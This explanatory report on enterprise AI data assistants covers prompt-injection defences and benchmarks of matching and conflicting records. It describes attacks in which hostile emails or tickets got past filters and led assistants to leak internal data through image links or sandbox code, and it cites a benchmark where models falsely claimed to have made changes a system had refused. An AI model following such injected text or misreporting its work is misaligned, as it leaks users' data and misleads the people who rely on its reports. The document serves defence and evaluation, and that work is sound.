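The most obvious defence is a filter that blocks incoming text that looks like an attack, but both EchoLeak and ReLeak got past Microsoft's. Ravia explains that hostile instructions can be about any subject, in any tone or language, and that developers have few good examples for training a filter. The EchoLeak email looked like ordinary instructions meant for its recipient.

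Help-desk tickets are especially hard to filter because nearly all of them ask someone to do something. A genuine ticket might ask the support team to look up a laptop's serial number and send it to a repair firm. If the filter blocks that ticket, the assistant may wrongly report that the laptop has no open ticket.

An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a filter catches 99% of hostile tickets and the attacker sends 100 different ones. If each has an independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

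**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who can learn which ones failed will succeed more often than this. If the same filter wrongly blocks 1% of genuine tickets, a help desk with 3,000 tickets will have 30 missing from its answers. A filter is still worth having because it stops crude attempts and can alert the security team, but the company should assume that some hostile text will reach the model.

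### Comparing the defences

The other defences don't depend on recognizing an attack. Each makes one or more of the three conditions harder to meet.

| Defence | Condition it targets | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep untrusted text away from the model | Exposure to an attacker's text | The assistant can't answer questions about what the text says | Outsiders can still enter false data |
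| Limit tools and data for each task | Private data and ways out | Someone has to define the limits | A permitted destination may be visible to outsiders |
| Block outbound links and images | Ways out | Answers can't show outside content | Approved sites, saved files and code may still send data |
| Require approval | Ways out | Interruptions | People approve without reading, and some leaks trigger no request |
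| Track where data came from | Exposure, by limiting what the text can cause | Legitimate work may be blocked | It depends on correct labels |

**Keeping untrusted text away from the model** works well for the laptop question because the analyst only wants to know whether each laptop has an open ticket. Ordinary code can read each ticket's status field, search its text for any of the 1,200 known serial numbers, and give the model only the ticket number, the status and the matching laptop. A stranger could still put a real serial number in a ticket and make it seem that someone is dealing with that laptop, but could not give the assistant instructions, because the model never reads the ticket's text.

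This doesn't work if the analyst asks why the updates are failing, because the reasons are in the ticket text. A separate model with no tools and no other data could read each ticket and choose a reason from a fixed list. A hostile ticket might then produce a wrong reason, but little else. Marking the ticket text as untrusted and leaving it in the main model's input is a weaker measure, because the model still reads the text and may follow instructions in it.

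**Limiting tools and data for each task** is the approach of DelegateGuard, which Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built and tested. Before the task starts, trusted software turns the user's request into a grant, which lists the kinds of data *L*, the operations *O* and the destinations *S* that the task needs. A program outside the model then checks every action that moves data. It allows operation *o* to send data of kinds *l* to destination *s* only if

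***l* ⊆ *L*, *o* ∈ *O* and *s* ∈ *S***

The program also checks which agent is acting and for what purpose, and whether anyone has revoked the grant. For the laptop question, *L* would contain device records, staff email addresses and IT tickets, and *S* would contain only the analyst's screen. If instructions hidden in a ticket led the model to propose sending the list to an outside server, the program would block the transfer because that server isn't in *S*.

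The researchers tested DelegateGuard on five kinds of office work, including sorting email and following up on customer records. They placed hostile instructions in tool results, shared memory and messages between agents, which gave 45 attacked cases across three types of violation. One open model proposed the action the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases and another did so in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of those actions. In a separate study of 90 longer multi-turn runs, it reduced the leakage rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed every task. Each check took microseconds.

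A 20% leakage rate is still far too high for a company to rely on this defence alone. The perfect completion rate is also less impressive because each kind of work had only one legitimate destination, so the limits seldom interfered with the work. Setting the limits probably takes most of the effort. The prototype used templates for its grants, and its protection depends on correct data labels and on grants that aren't too broad.

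Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a program that ignores the content and quantity of the data can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. Even the analyst's screen counts as visible to outsiders if the browser loads outside images in the answer. A company that limits destinations therefore also has to control what the answer can load.

**Blocking outbound links and images** can be strict when an assistant only reports information. The assistant's program can build the link to each cited ticket from the ticket number and remove every other link and image the model writes. Taler recommends cleaning the output when the browser displays it, which would have stopped SearchLeak's early image request. Companies should also review their approved sites, because any site that fetches an address supplied by a user could be used to leak data.

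ReLeak is a reason to include saved files and program code in that review. Code matters because current models count and join records much more accurately when they can run it. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Microsoft documented the sandbox as blocking outbound traffic, but the block failed. An administrator should test such a block by trying to reach an outside server from inside the sandbox.

**Requiring approval** makes sense for rare actions, such as emailing the list of laptops to a contractor. DelegateGuard's design requires a user's confirmation or a company rule before a grant can include a new outside destination. The approval screen should show the real destination and the data, taken directly from the proposed action, because a model that has followed a hostile instruction may also misdescribe the action. Approval would have done little against the image-based attacks on Copilot, since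 browsers don't normally ask before loading an image.

**Tracking where data came from** addresses the root of the problem most directly. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking before each tool call both whether the user has the authority for it and whether the content that prompted it should be allowed to use that authority. The analyst may look up anyone in the staff directory, but a stranger's ticket should not be able to trigger a lookup. Ravia makes a similar argument about EchoLeak, in which an email from outside the company caused the assistant to use data from inside it.

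Nobody can reliably tell which sentence in the input caused a model to request a lookup, so a cautious system has to treat everything the model does after reading an outsider's ticket as possibly influenced by that ticket. This can block legitimate work. For example, an assistant that read the tickets first could no longer use the staff directory to find out whose they were.

Changing the order of the lookups can avoid much of this drawback. In the laptop example, the assistant can read the tickets last. The program can withdraw all the other tools before the model sees any ticket text, and the analyst loses nothing because the only remaining step is to write the answer. The program still has to remove outside links and images from the answer, because the list of 87 laptops is already in the model's input.

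## Matching records that describe the same thing in different systems

Even with correct permissions and no hostile text, the assistant can give the analyst a wrong answer if it attaches a ticket to the wrong laptop. Entity resolution means deciding whether records in different places describe the same device, person or customer. Papadakis, Korovesis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ER*, distinguish two forms of it. Record linkage matches two lists that have no duplicates of their own, and deduplication finds repeats within a single list. The laptop question needs both, because the assistant has to link laptops to tickets, and if the device-management system lists some laptops twice, the count of 87 is too high before any linking starts.

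### Why the same laptop looks different in each system

When IT staff replace a broken laptop, they may give the new one the old network name. If they replace LT-0417 at the end of May, a ticket from March that mentions LT-0417 then seems to be about the new machine. If they reinstall a laptop's operating system under a new name, the device-management system may keep an entry for each name. The old entry will never show later security updates, because that installation no longer exists.

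People also type serial numbers into tickets by hand and confuse the letter O with zero, or I with 1, so an exact comparison finds no match. A warehouse may share one laptop among three shifts, but the inventory has room for only one name, so tickets from the other users appear unrelated to that laptop. If the company employs two people called Maria Garcia, a ticket that gives only her name could belong to either.

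These problems cause two kinds of error. A false match links records that describe different things, and a missed match leaves two records of the same thing unlinked. If the analyst is looking for neglected laptops, a false match is probably worse, because it can make one look as if someone is already working on it. A missed match may only lead the analyst to open a duplicate ticket.

Precision is the share of reported matches that are true. Recall is the share of true matches that the assistant reports.

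### How a small error rate ruins a large comparison

Suppose a company has 1,000 devices and 600 tickets, and 500 of the tickets each concern one device. Comparing every device with every ticket gives 600,000 pairs, of which 500 are true. A matching program with 95% recall finds 475 of them. It also wrongly accepts 0.1% of the 599,500 other pairs, which sounds excellent but produces about 600 false matches. Its precision is therefore

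**475 / (475 + 600) ≈ 44%**

More than half of the reported matches are wrong. The usual remedy, which database researchers call blocking, is to compare only pairs of records that have something in common, such as a user or part of a serial number. Suppose this leaves 5,000 candidate pairs, including all 500 true pairs.

| Pairs compared | False-match rate | True matches found | False matches | Precision |
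|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600,000 | 0.1% | 475 | about 600 | 44% |
| 5,000 candidates | 0.1% | 475 | about 5 | 99% |
| 5,000 candidates | 5% | 475 | 225 | 68% |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it. The 4,500 wrong candidates are on the list because they resemble true matches, so the program will wrongly match them more often than random pairs. Blocking removes only the false matches that fall outside the candidates. If all 600 false matches had been among the 4,500 wrong candidates, the false-match rate for those candidates would be about 13%, and precision would still be 44%. A company that tests a matching program on random pairs will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

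Blocking can also lose true pairs, and no later step can recover them. If blocking keeps 98% of the true pairs and the program then recognizes 95% of those, overall recall is 93%. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, measured such losses on public test data. Among 194,000 music records, a search for similar text missed 67 true pairs, and adding differently configured searches recovered only 11. Among five million records in another set, a separate search for identical identifiers found seven pairs that the text searches had missed. For laptops, this suggests collecting candidates both by exact serial number and by similar wording.

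The number of pairs also affects whether a language model can do the matching. In tests by Pavani and colleagues at Walmart, a leading language model cost about $450 per million pairs and took about two seconds per pair. At those rates, judging all 600,000 pairs one at a time would cost $270 and take nearly two weeks. Judging only the 5,000 candidates would cost $2.25 and take less than three hours, which is still too slow for an analyst waiting for an answer. The researchers instead had the model label examples and trained a small program on them. The small program cost $12 per million pairs, and its fastest version judged more than 200,000 pairs a second.

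It's hard to know in advance which small program to use. Of the three types tested, two each scored highest on three datasets, and the best F1 score on one set of bibliographic records was only 0.54. A vendor's accuracy figure from someone else's data is therefore weak evidence of how well its product will match a company's tickets.

### Weighing the fields that agree and disagree

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter published the classic method for judging whether two records match. For each field, it uses the probability *m* that the field agrees when the records match and the probability *u* that it agrees when they don't. A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) points to the pair's score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative, and a missing field adds nothing.

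With invented probabilities for the 1,000 devices and 600 tickets, the weights might be:

| Field | Agrees in true pairs (*m*) | Agrees in other pairs (*u*) | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 90% | 0.01% | +13.1 | −3.3 |
| User's surname | 95% | 0.6% | +7.3 | −4.3 |
| Laptop model | 98% | 25% | +2.0 | −5.2 |

A matching serial number is much stronger evidence than a matching model, because unrelated records rarely share a serial number, while a quarter of unrelated pairs share a model. Of all the pairs, only one in 1,200 is a true match, so a pair must score more than about 10.2 points to be more likely a match than not.

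If the ticket has no serial number but the surname and model agree, the score is 9.3 points and the chance of a true match is about 34%, though a person or a language model might easily accept the link. If the serial number and model agree but the surname doesn't, as might happen with a shared machine, the score is 10.8 and the chance is about 60%. If the surname and model agree but someone typed the letter O for a zero in the serial number, the chance falls to 5%. A better table would therefore treat a nearly identical serial number as a separate outcome with its own weight.

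The program accepts pairs that score above an upper cutoff, rejects pairs that score below a lower one, and passes the rest to a person. Adding the points assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, which isn't always true. If everyone in a family-run sales team has the same surname and the same model of laptop, adding the points for both fields counts much the same evidence twice.

Records with few details are hard to match because they contain nothing that would rule out a wrong match. A ticket that says only "Maria's laptop won't update" could refer to the laptop of either Maria Garcia. If the program accepts both links and assumes that records matching the same ticket must match each other, it merges the two women's laptops into one. Pavani and colleagues found that this assumption reduced F1 from 0.667 to 0.002 on the five million records, because common values linked unrelated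 records in chains. On a set of bibliographic references where the individual links were very reliable, it raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.89.

Their remedy is to compare a few records from each group directly before merging the groups, and to block the merge if any comparison fails. They also use vetoes, which reject a pair outright if both records have an identifier and the two values clearly differ. On restaurant records, vetoes raised purity, a measure of how rarely a group mixes different restaurants, from 53% to 84%, but purity fell slightly on three of the other five datasets. For laptops, a veto on clearly different serial numbers seems sensible, provided that mistaking the letter O for a zero doesn't trigger it.

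### Wrong joins, confused identifiers and missing rows

A careful matching program doesn't help if the assistant writes a query that bypasses it. Ahmed lists five ways a model's queries go wrong, three of which concern the links between records. In all three, the query can run without producing an error.

Joining tables on the wrong field can match unrelated records. Suppose the device-management system and the ticketing system both have a column called "device_id". In the first, it numbers the company's laptops from 1 to 1,200. In the second, it numbers the rows of that system's own equipment list from 1 to 1,200. Joining on "device_id" would match every laptop to a record, but nearly always the wrong one. A join on the right field can also mislead. A laptop with three open tickets takes up three rows in the combined table, so a script that counts rows instead of laptops will report too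 many.

Identifier confusion means using the wrong kind of number for a system. If the assistant searches for a laptop's asset tag in a ticket system that uses serial numbers, it finds nothing and may report that the laptop has no open ticket. Ahmed argues that a model doesn't inherently understand these distinctions, so a company shouldn't rely on a sentence in the prompt to explain them.

Joins can drop records without warning, just as cut-off pages do. The most common type of join keeps only rows that have a match in the other table. Suppose six of the 87 unpatched laptops are too new to be in the inventory, and five more belong to contractors who aren't in the staff directory. After the list is joined to both, it contains 76 laptops. The 11 missing laptops may well be the ones that most need attention, since nobody has finished registering them.

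### How often assistants get such questions right

The Data Agent Benchmark tests these problems more directly than most benchmarks. Ma and colleagues spent about two months interviewing six companies that were building assistants for their own data, then used public datasets to reproduce the difficulties the companies described. The current version has 104 questions on 17 datasets and uses four kinds of database. The assistant has to reconcile identifiers with different formats in 73% of the questions and extract values from free text in 84%.

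Some identifiers are easy to reconcile, such as a book that is "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another. Others resemble hand-typed serial numbers. In a dataset on government spending, the researchers replaced characters with lookalikes, such as the letter O for zero, with a probability of about 10% per character, separately in each table. If four characters of an award number have lookalikes, the chance that both copies remain unchanged is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

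Each of three assistants had five attempts at every question. Averaged across the datasets, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on a first attempt, Gemini-3.1-Pro 52% and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 48%. When one correct answer in five attempts was enough, no assistant got more than 70% of the questions right. On the spending data, the best score was 50%.

The scoring script checked whether the correct answer appeared in the response but didn't penalize extra wrong information. An assistant that listed all 87 unpatched laptops plus 40 patched ones would pass, so the score may not reflect the kind of error that false matches produce.

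The researchers used GPT-5 to classify 196 failed attempts. Of those that ended in a wrong answer, it attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a faulty plan and 11% to choosing the wrong data. In one implementation error, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and mislabeled patients. One faulty plan averaged the ratings of individual books when the question required an average over all the reviews.

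The exact shares are uncertain. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the same failures as implementation errors, 42% as planning errors and 13% as wrong data. A human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5 on only 20 of 30 cases. But both models and the reviewer ranked the causes in the same order, so it's fairly safe to conclude that these assistants usually found the right tables and then mishandled them. According to hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, which summarizes a talk by Shankar, one of the benchmark's creators, assistants often kept to their first plan after the data had contradicted it.

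But the assistants had little chance to choose the wrong system, because no question involved more than six databases and each assistant received a description of them. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) made the choice harder by offering between 11 and 166 databases. The best assistant, using GPT-5.6 Sol, chose exactly the right set for 61% of 815 tasks. On tasks that needed separate contributions from several databases, the top ten search results included 84% of the required databases, but included all of them for only 61% of the tasks. A company with dozens of connected systems should expect missed databases as well as bad joins.

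The 57% figure is already dated, because the three models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which did well in the tests on the fictional financial company, and better programs around the models have also raised scores. The public leaderboard of UC Berkeley's EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL uses an earlier version of the benchmark, with 54 questions on 12 datasets. In *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, Torres and Mills (2026) report that their company's system, Permute, scored 94.7%, which put it first among 40 entries when they submitted it in September. That score isn't directly comparable with the 57%, because the earlier version seems to be easier. Gemini-3.1-Pro got 60% on a set of 54 questions from 12 datasets, but 52% on all 104.

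The comparisons within the older version are more useful. Claude Opus 4.6, in the benchmark's standard program, scored 55.5%. Permute's program with the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 84.1%, and adding a learned layer that identifies what each column means raised this to 94.7%. For example, the layer labels both "buyer_id" in one department's system and "customer_id" in another's as customer identifiers. The full system cost about $83 for the 54 questions, or roughly $1.50 each, partly because it kept checking answers after finding them. In several runs the researchers inspected, it found the answer within about five tool calls and then made around 15 more to verify it.

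The best models may still fail on messy data. In September 2026, the analyst firm Signal65 tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 280 jobs. The model completed all 160 jobs on what the firm calls governed data, which presumably means data that someone has cleaned and documented. Its only four failures were on "as-found" data. Four failures are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a company has more reason to improve its records when a model is this reliable on clean data.

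### Remedies and their costs

**A maintained identifier map** is the most effective remedy for questions that people ask repeatedly. It is a table that lists every identifier of each laptop or person, so the assistant can look up a link instead of guessing it. It can form part of the registry that Ahmed recommends. For network names, the map needs dates:

| Serial number | Asset tag | Network name | From | Until |
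|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7KQ20R8 | A-0932 | LT-0417 | January 12 | May 30 |
| 3MX51T4 | A-1188 | LT-0417 | June 2 | present |

With this table, the assistant can tell that a ticket from March about LT-0417 concerns the laptop with asset tag A-0932. The gain of about ten percentage points from Permute's learned layer is some evidence that working out such links beforehand helps. However, that layer mainly links columns, and the assistant still has to verify which individual customers match.

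The main drawback of a map between systems is the work of keeping it up to date. If a company replaces its 1,200 laptops every four years, someone has to record about six replacements a week, as well as every reinstallation, new employee and departure. An out-of-date map is dangerous because its wrong links look certain. It's often less work to collect the right identifier at the start, for example by letting users pick from a list of their registered laptops on the ticket form. Automatically filling in the serial number of the machine that sent the ticket would be less reliable, since people with a broken laptop tend to report it from another one.

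A general warning about bad identifiers helps less than a map between identifiers. Ma and colleagues altered each dataset and gave the assistants hints about the changes. Without the hints for the spending data, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro searched less, never discovered that the award numbers had been altered, and returned wrong answers. But on a question that the altered identifiers didn't affect, a hint led one assistant to abandon a correct answer. Across all datasets, removing the hints changed accuracy by at most four points.

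**Asking the user** makes sense when several candidates remain. In Ahmed's design, the assistant accepts a single permitted match, offers a choice if there are several, and stops if there are none, having checked permissions before it shows any names. Papadakis and colleagues likewise propose treating a question to a person as one possible step, with a cost in time that the program weighs against the expected gain in accuracy. In its simplest form, the assistant should ask when

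**chance of a wrong match × cost of a wrong match > cost of asking**

If a wrong match wastes ten minutes of the analyst's time and a question takes 30 seconds to answer, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of error is above 5%. It should ask about the laptop with a 60% chance of a true match, but not about one with a 99% chance. If 12 of the 87 laptops are doubtful, it should ask about them in a single list instead of interrupting the analyst 12 times.

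Luo and colleagues tested assistants on 105 ambiguous tasks and found that asking the user one question raised the share in which the assistant chose exactly the right databases from 18–20% to 58–61%, depending on the model. The user was simulated and always knew which of two meanings was intended, whereas a real analyst may not know which Maria Garcia sent the ticket. The experiment also concerned the choice between databases, so it is only indirect evidence about choosing between records.

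The assistant can show which field it used to match each record by adding one column to its answer. Suppose it reports 31 laptops with open tickets, of which it matched 22 by serial number, six by network name and three only by the user's name. The analyst can concentrate on the nine not matched by serial number. At half a minute each, checking them takes less than five minutes, compared with more than 15 for the whole list. The program that performs the join should fill in this column, because the model might give a plausible but wrong explanation of how the program matched the records.

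**Counting unmatched records** catches many omissions that would otherwise go unnoticed, and it takes only a few lines of code. After each join, the script should count how many records went in, how many found exactly one partner, how many found several and how many found none. In the earlier example, the assistant would report that 76 of the 87 laptops have a known user, six are not in the inventory and five have an employee number that isn't in the directory. The script should count unmatched tickets too. If 14 open tickets about the update match no laptop, up to 14 laptops that appear to have no ticket may actually have one.

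These counts don't reveal false matches. The join on "device_id" leaves no laptop unmatched, even though it produces false matches. Comparing a second field can catch them. With the invented figures above, the laptop model should agree in about 98% of correctly joined pairs but only about 25% of unrelated ones, so a script that compares models after the join would detect the problem. Where the systems share no second field, someone has to read a sample of the joined records.

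## Choosing between conflicting, outdated and missing records

Suppose the assistant has matched every record to the right laptop. For one of the 87 machines, the device-management system shows this month's update as missing, but that laptop last reported its status 19 days ago. A technician closed a ticket about it on Monday with the comment "updated by hand". A plan in the document store schedules its update for next Thursday. The assistant has to work out from these three records whether the laptop is still vulnerable.

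Current models are much worse at handling conflicting, outdated and missing records than at joining and counting records. They may trust a stale record, take a plan as proof that someone did the work, or stop at the first plausible value. They may also miss a later correction in another system, or accept a false assumption in the question.

### When the obvious record is wrong

When Gruenbaum and colleagues let models run code, the four strongest models (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol) each correctly answered 22 to 25 of the 27 questions about the fictional financial-technology company. Every rule needed to answer a question was in the question itself or in a company document.

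In the eight further questions, the obvious record was wrong, and each answer depended on a fact that no question or document stated. The researchers ran six models in two programs, one with code and one without. Each of these 12 agents attempted every question three times. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 without code, got 18 of its 24 runs right. GPT-6 Astra got 13 without code and 12 with it. The other four models got at most 6. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, had answered 25 of the 27 questions whose rules were stated.

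One of the eight questions was how much service credit, a discount for poor service, the company owed a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The contract in Salesforce ran from September 19, 2023 to September 19, 2024, and its credit field showed 0%, but an agent that relied on that record alone got the question wrong.

On a recorded call in August 2024, the salesperson, Ana Dalewick, had promised a credit of 5 percentage points for every calendar month of the contract in which Dovewood opened an urgent ticket. The credit had a cap of 15 points and ran from the first such month. The agent had to find this remark among Dovewood's 23 recorded calls and apply the rule to the tickets in Zendesk. Dovewood had opened 11 tickets, and the four urgent ones fell in December, March, May and September. The credit was therefore

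**min(4 × 5%, 15%) = 15%**

It started in December 2023 and covered the 10 months to the end of the contract. A run counted as correct only if the agent got the percentage, starting month and number of months right. The agents did this in 10 of 36 runs.

The benchmark accepts only the 15% credit as correct, but a finance department might dispute that answer. Dalewick admitted on the call that the credit was "not in the contract paperwork yet", and some companies would owe nothing until someone signed an amendment. At a real company, the most useful answer would say that the contract shows no credit and that a salesperson promised 15% on a call.

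The agents did best when someone had stated the missing fact aloud, and worst when they had only dates to go on:

| Evidence for the right answer | Questions | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| A remark on a recorded call | 4 | 54 of 144 |
| An old report that shows how the company calculates a figure | 1 | 12 of 36 |
| A field that names the system of record | 1 | 7 of 36 |
| Dates on several similar records | 2 | 1 of 72 |

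One of the two hardest questions concerned an old roadmap project in Jira that had stopped changing and a new one that had replaced it. The agents had to notice this and count open work only in the new project, and none did. For the other, a customer had received three renewal offers, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. An agent that picked an offer at random and read it correctly would be right in about 12 of 36 runs, but the 12 agents were right once. Something probably drew them to the wrong offers, but the researchers kept no record of the answers, so they can't say what it was. (The paper's abstract gives 84 attempts at these two questions, which would fit 14 agents. The results section reports 12 agents, and therefore 72 attempts.)

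The strongest agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also searched least on these two questions. They averaged 7 to 17 tool calls, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six questions, and never declined to answer. They seem to have stopped searching once they found a plausible value.

The researchers all work for Eon, which makes the benchmark. They tested the agents on one generated company, and the best agent's score of 75% has a 95% interval of 55% to 88%, so the ranking of the agents is uncertain. One success in 72 runs is still too low to be explained by chance. The researchers haven't measured how well a person would do on the eight questions.

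### Stopping too early

Stopping at the first acceptable result is common in other settings too. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write documentation, cites earlier research in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on a site that controlled which products appeared first. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the hard version 50 times, each time stopping on page 1 of 88 and buying an acceptable product that was not the best one.

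*SlackBench* provides better evidence about workplaces. Its 140 tasks concern a research group's chat workspace, which has about 3,000 messages in 15 channels and is linked to 14 code repositories and 9 Google Docs. People and AI agents produced the messages while carrying out real research projects, and people wrote or substantially rewrote about 70% of them. The researchers tested 33 combinations of model and agent program. Gemini 4 Argon in Google's Antigravity program scored highest, at about 80%, and most others scored below 66%.

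Three researchers who had not helped to build the test, and who could use AI tools such as Claude Code, averaged 84.5%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 92%. The best agent's score falls within that interval, so the test doesn't show that people with AI tools are better than the best agent. Agents have improved quickly on this kind of work. In 2025, the best agent that Choubey, Peng and colleagues tested in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* averaged 33 out of 100.

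A common failure in *SlackBench* was checking an answer only near where the agent had found it. Asked for the last meeting between two colleagues, an agent might find a meeting in one channel, see no later one in the surrounding messages, and miss a later meeting in another channel. The same mistake in the laptop question would be to search only the IT support queue for a ticket that a technician has moved to the security queue.

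More searching doesn't always help. In one run, an agent had to name a paper that a colleague had mentioned. It found the colleague's message about reading "the EM paper" but never worked out what EM stood for, although it twice opened the channel containing the full title. After more than 90 steps, it named a different paper that the team had discussed nearby.

Agents did better when they could read the exported chat history as files than when they had to request messages through tools. Overall scores rose in all seven comparisons, by an average of 7.85 percentage points. Agents with files used 59% of their calls to read whole passages and 30% to search, compared with 27% and 51% for agents with tools. Agents probably notice more context when they read a channel from start to finish. For Claude Opus 5.5, file access also cut the cost by 54%.

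A company should be careful about copying this setup, because an export bypasses the permission checks on each user and starts to go out of date immediately. A tool that returns a whole thread or a long stretch of a channel, limited to what the user may see, is a safer way to get some of the benefit.

Sometimes the tool itself hides the competing record. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to do things like cancel the flight reservation for a named person when two reservations matched. They varied what the search returned and counted how often the agent went ahead without asking:

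| Search result | 36 earlier models | Three of the newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always opened the second reservation when the search results included a count showing that it existed. When the search returned only the first match, they went ahead about as often as when there was only one reservation. The experiment measured actions, but an assistant that only reports information has the same problem. If a laptop has three tickets and the ticketing system's search returns one, even an excellent model will sometimes describe the wrong ticket. An easy fix is to include the total number of matches in every search result.

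### Outdated records and unfinished plans

An agent may find a correction and still give the outdated answer. One *SlackBench* question was whether a researcher had used the newer or the older version of a software test. According to an early message, the newer version lacked a necessary option. The team later added the option and ran the experiments with the newer version. The agent found the early message, then loaded the channel's recent history to check whether anything had changed. That history included the messages about this change, but the agent still answered "the older version".

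Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how strongly an outdated document can mislead a model. They collected 317 questions about medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had changed, then gave models a document that supported the old answer. In one experiment, the document overturned 30% of the answers that a Llama model had got right without it, and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. Stronger models are vulnerable too. A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

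Companies often give their assistants a similar instruction, which is sensible because a model has no other information about the company's laptops. But it therefore has nothing to compare an old record with. The models in the experiment followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so the danger comes from outdated documents that reach the model without a warning.

Choosing the newest record doesn't work for questions about the past. An auditor who asks which laptops lacked the update on the day of a break-in, for example, needs the old values. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a deadline that a team moved from September 1 to September 2. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly gave the current deadline, but when asked for the deadline before the change, it gave the new one again, even though the old one was in the records.

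The test has 1,613 questions about simulated projects in which earlier versions of messages, reports and slides remain available. With 10 retrieved records, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 36% of the questions about conflicts between sources and 33% of those about a particular point in time. With 50 records, it answered 55% and 56%. Much of the difficulty was in the search, which found only 41% of the necessary evidence with 10 records and 57% with 50. Most company assistants can search again, but the agents in this test couldn't, so these scores probably underestimate what current assistants can do.

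An agent can also mistake a plan for completed work. *SlackBench* includes a question about a section of a paper that the team had proposed but never written. An agent might invent the section's contents by summarizing nearby analysis files instead of looking for the section. In the laptop example, the plan for next Thursday shows only that someone intends to install the update.

The technician's comment "updated by hand" is better evidence than a plan, but it is still only a claim. This matters more as companies let agents write in their ticketing systems. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), models made false claims in 290 of the runs in which they broke a rule, most often claiming to have made a change that the system had refused. If such a model writes "update installed" in a ticket, a reporting assistant may repeat it as fact. The paper recommends checking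 the system itself after an agent reports a change.

### Questions that assume something false

An analyst might ask why the IT team postponed the update on the directors' laptops, although nobody postponed it. The assistant can easily put together a convincing but false reason from, for example, complaints about restarts or a rescheduled meeting.

*SlackBench* has 48 tasks in which the question contains a false premise, the answer doesn't exist, or the answer falls outside the period given in the question. An agent scores only if it correctly identifies the problem. The table compares these scores with those on ordinary search questions.

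| Agent | Search questions | Unanswerable or false-premise questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.7% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| Muse Wonder (in Meta's own program) | 81.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (in the OpenHands program) | 60.9% | 25.7% |
| People with AI tools | 91% | 90% |

An assistant that is good at finding answers may still fail to detect when there is none. Muse Wonder was the best at searching, but it accepted far more unanswerable questions than Gemini 4 Argon did. File access didn't reliably help, since scores on these tasks fell in three of the seven comparisons.

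In one task, the user asked which experimental condition Jordan had recommended removing. Nancy had made the recommendation, and Jordan had only agreed. The agent noticed this while reading the messages, decided it made no difference, and credited Jordan in its answer. The same mistake about who approved a security exception could be serious.

OpenAI's models often gave a specific answer first and mentioned only at the end that it rested on a different assumption. GPT-6 Astra did this on 25% of these tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol on 21%, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 5.5. A reader in a hurry may miss the correction. Telling the models to put corrections in the first sentence seems worth trying, although *SlackBench* didn't test different prompts.

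A false statement from the user can make a model more or less careful. Zhao and colleagues compared requests to delete or deactivate a record, with and without a false assurance that nothing depended on it. When the search result contradicted the assurance, earlier models went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% without the assurance, apparently because it gave them something to check. But when the user wrongly said that only one record matched, the share rose from 65% to 78%.

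Searching can also make a vague question look clear. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) includes a question that refers to "we" without saying who that is. After finding search results on a likely topic, a model treated its guess as settled. If an analyst asks about "our laptops", the assistant should say whether it took this to mean the whole company's laptops or the security team's.

### A system of record for each field

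The most useful remedy is to decide in advance which system to believe, field by field. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) describes how companies do this when they merge customer databases. They keep one authoritative "golden" record for each customer, and survivorship rules determine which source supplies each field. An assistant can use the same kind of rules without merging anything. For the laptop question, they might be:

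| Field | System of record | Do not rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the update is installed | Device management, if the laptop has reported since the update came out | Ticket comments, rollout plans |
| Who has the laptop | Asset inventory | The name on an old ticket |
| Whether a ticket is open | The ticket's status field | Chat messages saying that someone fixed it |
| Whether the laptop is exempt from the update | Signed security exceptions that are still in force | A manager's remark in chat |

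The rules have to be specific to each field because no single system is right about everything. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two cloud storage folders with identical settings, both flagged as publicly readable. One holds images for a website, so the warning doesn't matter. The other holds payment exports, and a signed document accepts the risk for a temporary project. The assistant can't distinguish the two from the live settings alone, so it also needs the documents.

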